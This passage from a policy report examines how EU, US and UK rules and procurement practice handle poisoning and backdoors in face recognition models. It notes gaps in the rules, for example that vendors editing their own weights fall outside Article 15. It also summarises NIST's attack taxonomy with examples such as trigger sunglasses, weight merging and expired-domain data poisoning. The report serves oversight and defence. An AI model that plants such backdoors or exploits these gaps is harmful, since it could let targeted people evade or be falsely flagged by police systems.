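These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and migration among the affected fields, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists law enforcement and border control. High-risk systems built into certain regulated products have until 2 August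 2028.

The EU says the delay happened because neither the technical standards nor the national arrangements for assessing compliance were ready. The missing standards matter for poisoning because Article 15 does not specify how many images a vendor must check or which detection methods it must try. Until the standards exist, a vendor and a buyer can reasonably disagree about what counts as an appropriate measure.

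Products already on the market when the duties begin have a further grace period. Under the 2024 Act, they had to comply only if their design changed significantly, but those intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys a model in 2027 may therefore use it for some time before Article 15 applies.

The wording of Article 15 also leaves a gap for vendors that edit their own models. It requires the vendor to make its system resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit the system's weaknesses. This covers attacks by an intruder or the buyer of an expired domain, but the vendor is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Concealing the edit would presumably breach the vendor's other duties, but an assessor who checks only its defences against outsiders would have no reason to look for one.

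Passport gates may fall outside the rules, even though impersonation at a gate is among the most obvious uses of a one-to-one backdoor or a merge. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers remote identification, such as searching a crowd for people on a watchlist, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. Its section on borders also excludes the verification of travel documents.

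Under the Act, an outside body assessing a high-risk system can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, if other means of checking have proved insufficient. That access would permit a rank check. However, it comes too late for anyone choosing a system in 2026, and vendors that apply the official standards in full can often assess their own biometric products instead.

### American rules and the maker's name

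American procurement law works mainly by excluding companies. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 stops federal agencies from buying listed surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, and from contracting with companies that use such equipment. Local police can still buy it with their own money, though not with federal grants.

The FCC's rules extend beyond government buyers, and the agency has kept tightening them. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* that the FCC's import ban would also cover older Huawei and ZTE equipment. The component rule behind the two October bans took effect on October 13. Before then, an otherwise lawful device could contain parts made by a listed company.

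None of these rules requires a vendor not on the list to show how it trained its model. A White House memorandum of April 2025, known as M-25-21, comes closer by requiring federal agencies to test high-impact AI, including systems that identify people in public places, before using it. But an agency without access to the model or its data is allowed to query the system and observe the results instead, and such tests are likely to miss a behaviour aimed at one person. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

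### British rules still in preparation

HMICFRS confirmed in November 2026 that Britain has no comprehensive statute on police face recognition. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026) reports that when the House of Lords questioned Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood in July, she maintained that a legal basis already existed, citing court decisions, common law powers and data protection duties. Only about 18 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were then using live face recognition in some form.

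The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law specific to facial recognition, a legal code of practice for police and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also commits the government to rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender or race, but this testing would not reveal that a vendor had trained a model not to recognise one particular person.

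The details of the UK's facial recognition oversight plans that matter for manipulation are unsettled. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that the commissioner, William Webster, has asked who will judge whether a given technology works, how technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when a police force breaks them.

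Central purchasing may have more effect than the new law. The UK government plans to spend £11.6 million on buying and coordinating live face recognition nationally, and more than £26 million on a national face recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*. One national buyer could afford audits, a second model and inspectors, and would have more power than a single police force to demand access from the vendor. But if every force used the same model, a malicious behaviour planted in it would reach all of them.

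### Official terms and advice

Besides its face recognition tests, NIST publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives buyers and vendors a common vocabulary. Four of its categories cover most attacks on the training and weights of face recognition models.

| NIST's term | What the attacker achieves | Example in face recognition |
|---|---|---|
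| Availability poisoning | Altered data makes the model worse for everyone | General loss of accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Altered data causes errors on a few chosen inputs | A model that misidentifies one person's ordinary photographs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Altered data makes the model respond to a trigger | The purple sunglasses of Chen and colleagues |
| Model poisoning | A direct change to the model adds the behaviour | Shattering and merging |

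The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the labels, the source code or the model itself. Buyers could use these categories to write more precise contracts. A vendor's promise to resist data poisoning by outsiders does not cover edits to the weights by employees or contractors, so the buyer also needs a promise that they have made none.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes and signing trusted versions of a dataset. It also warns about expired domains, which Carlini and colleagues exploited. The advice suits an organisation that trains models and wants to protect its data from outsiders. A police force that receives a compiled program would have to require the same steps in its contract with the vendor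 and find someone to check that they were followed.

British regulators have concentrated on police forces' own data. In August 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the ICO, the data protection regulator, had recommended that forces check accuracy and bias and confirm that they were allowed to use the photographs in their databases. Better control of these databases makes it harder for an insider to replace a watchlist photograph, but it does not protect the extractor.

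### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

A vendor can object to most of these demands on commercial grounds. Its training data, methods and weights may be all that distinguishes its product from a competitor's, and a customer who copied the weights could stop paying. The vendor can also argue that secrecy protects the customer, as the experiments with adversarial glasses suggest. The training photographs also show real people, so giving them to every police force that asks could break data protection law.

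Inspection under controlled conditions would address much of vendors' objection to disclosure. Vendors already send compiled programs to NIST for testing, and they could let an accredited laboratory examine weights under a confidentiality agreement. They could also disclose hashes and counts of photographs per person without revealing any faces. Security is a valid reason not to publish the weights, but keeping them secret does not protect against the vendor's own staff. It does not reliably stop outsiders either, since adversarial enrolment has fooled commercial services whose weights were secret.

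In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a police force had failed to meet its legal duty to consider equality when it used live face recognition without establishing whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had declined, citing commercial confidentiality, to disclose details that would have allowed a test. The judges thought this refusal might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty.

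The judgment gives a British police force a strong reason to reject a product that independent experts aren't allowed to examine. But because it rests on equality law, it would apply more clearly to a model that secretly flags members of one ethnic group than to a model edited to hide one fugitive.
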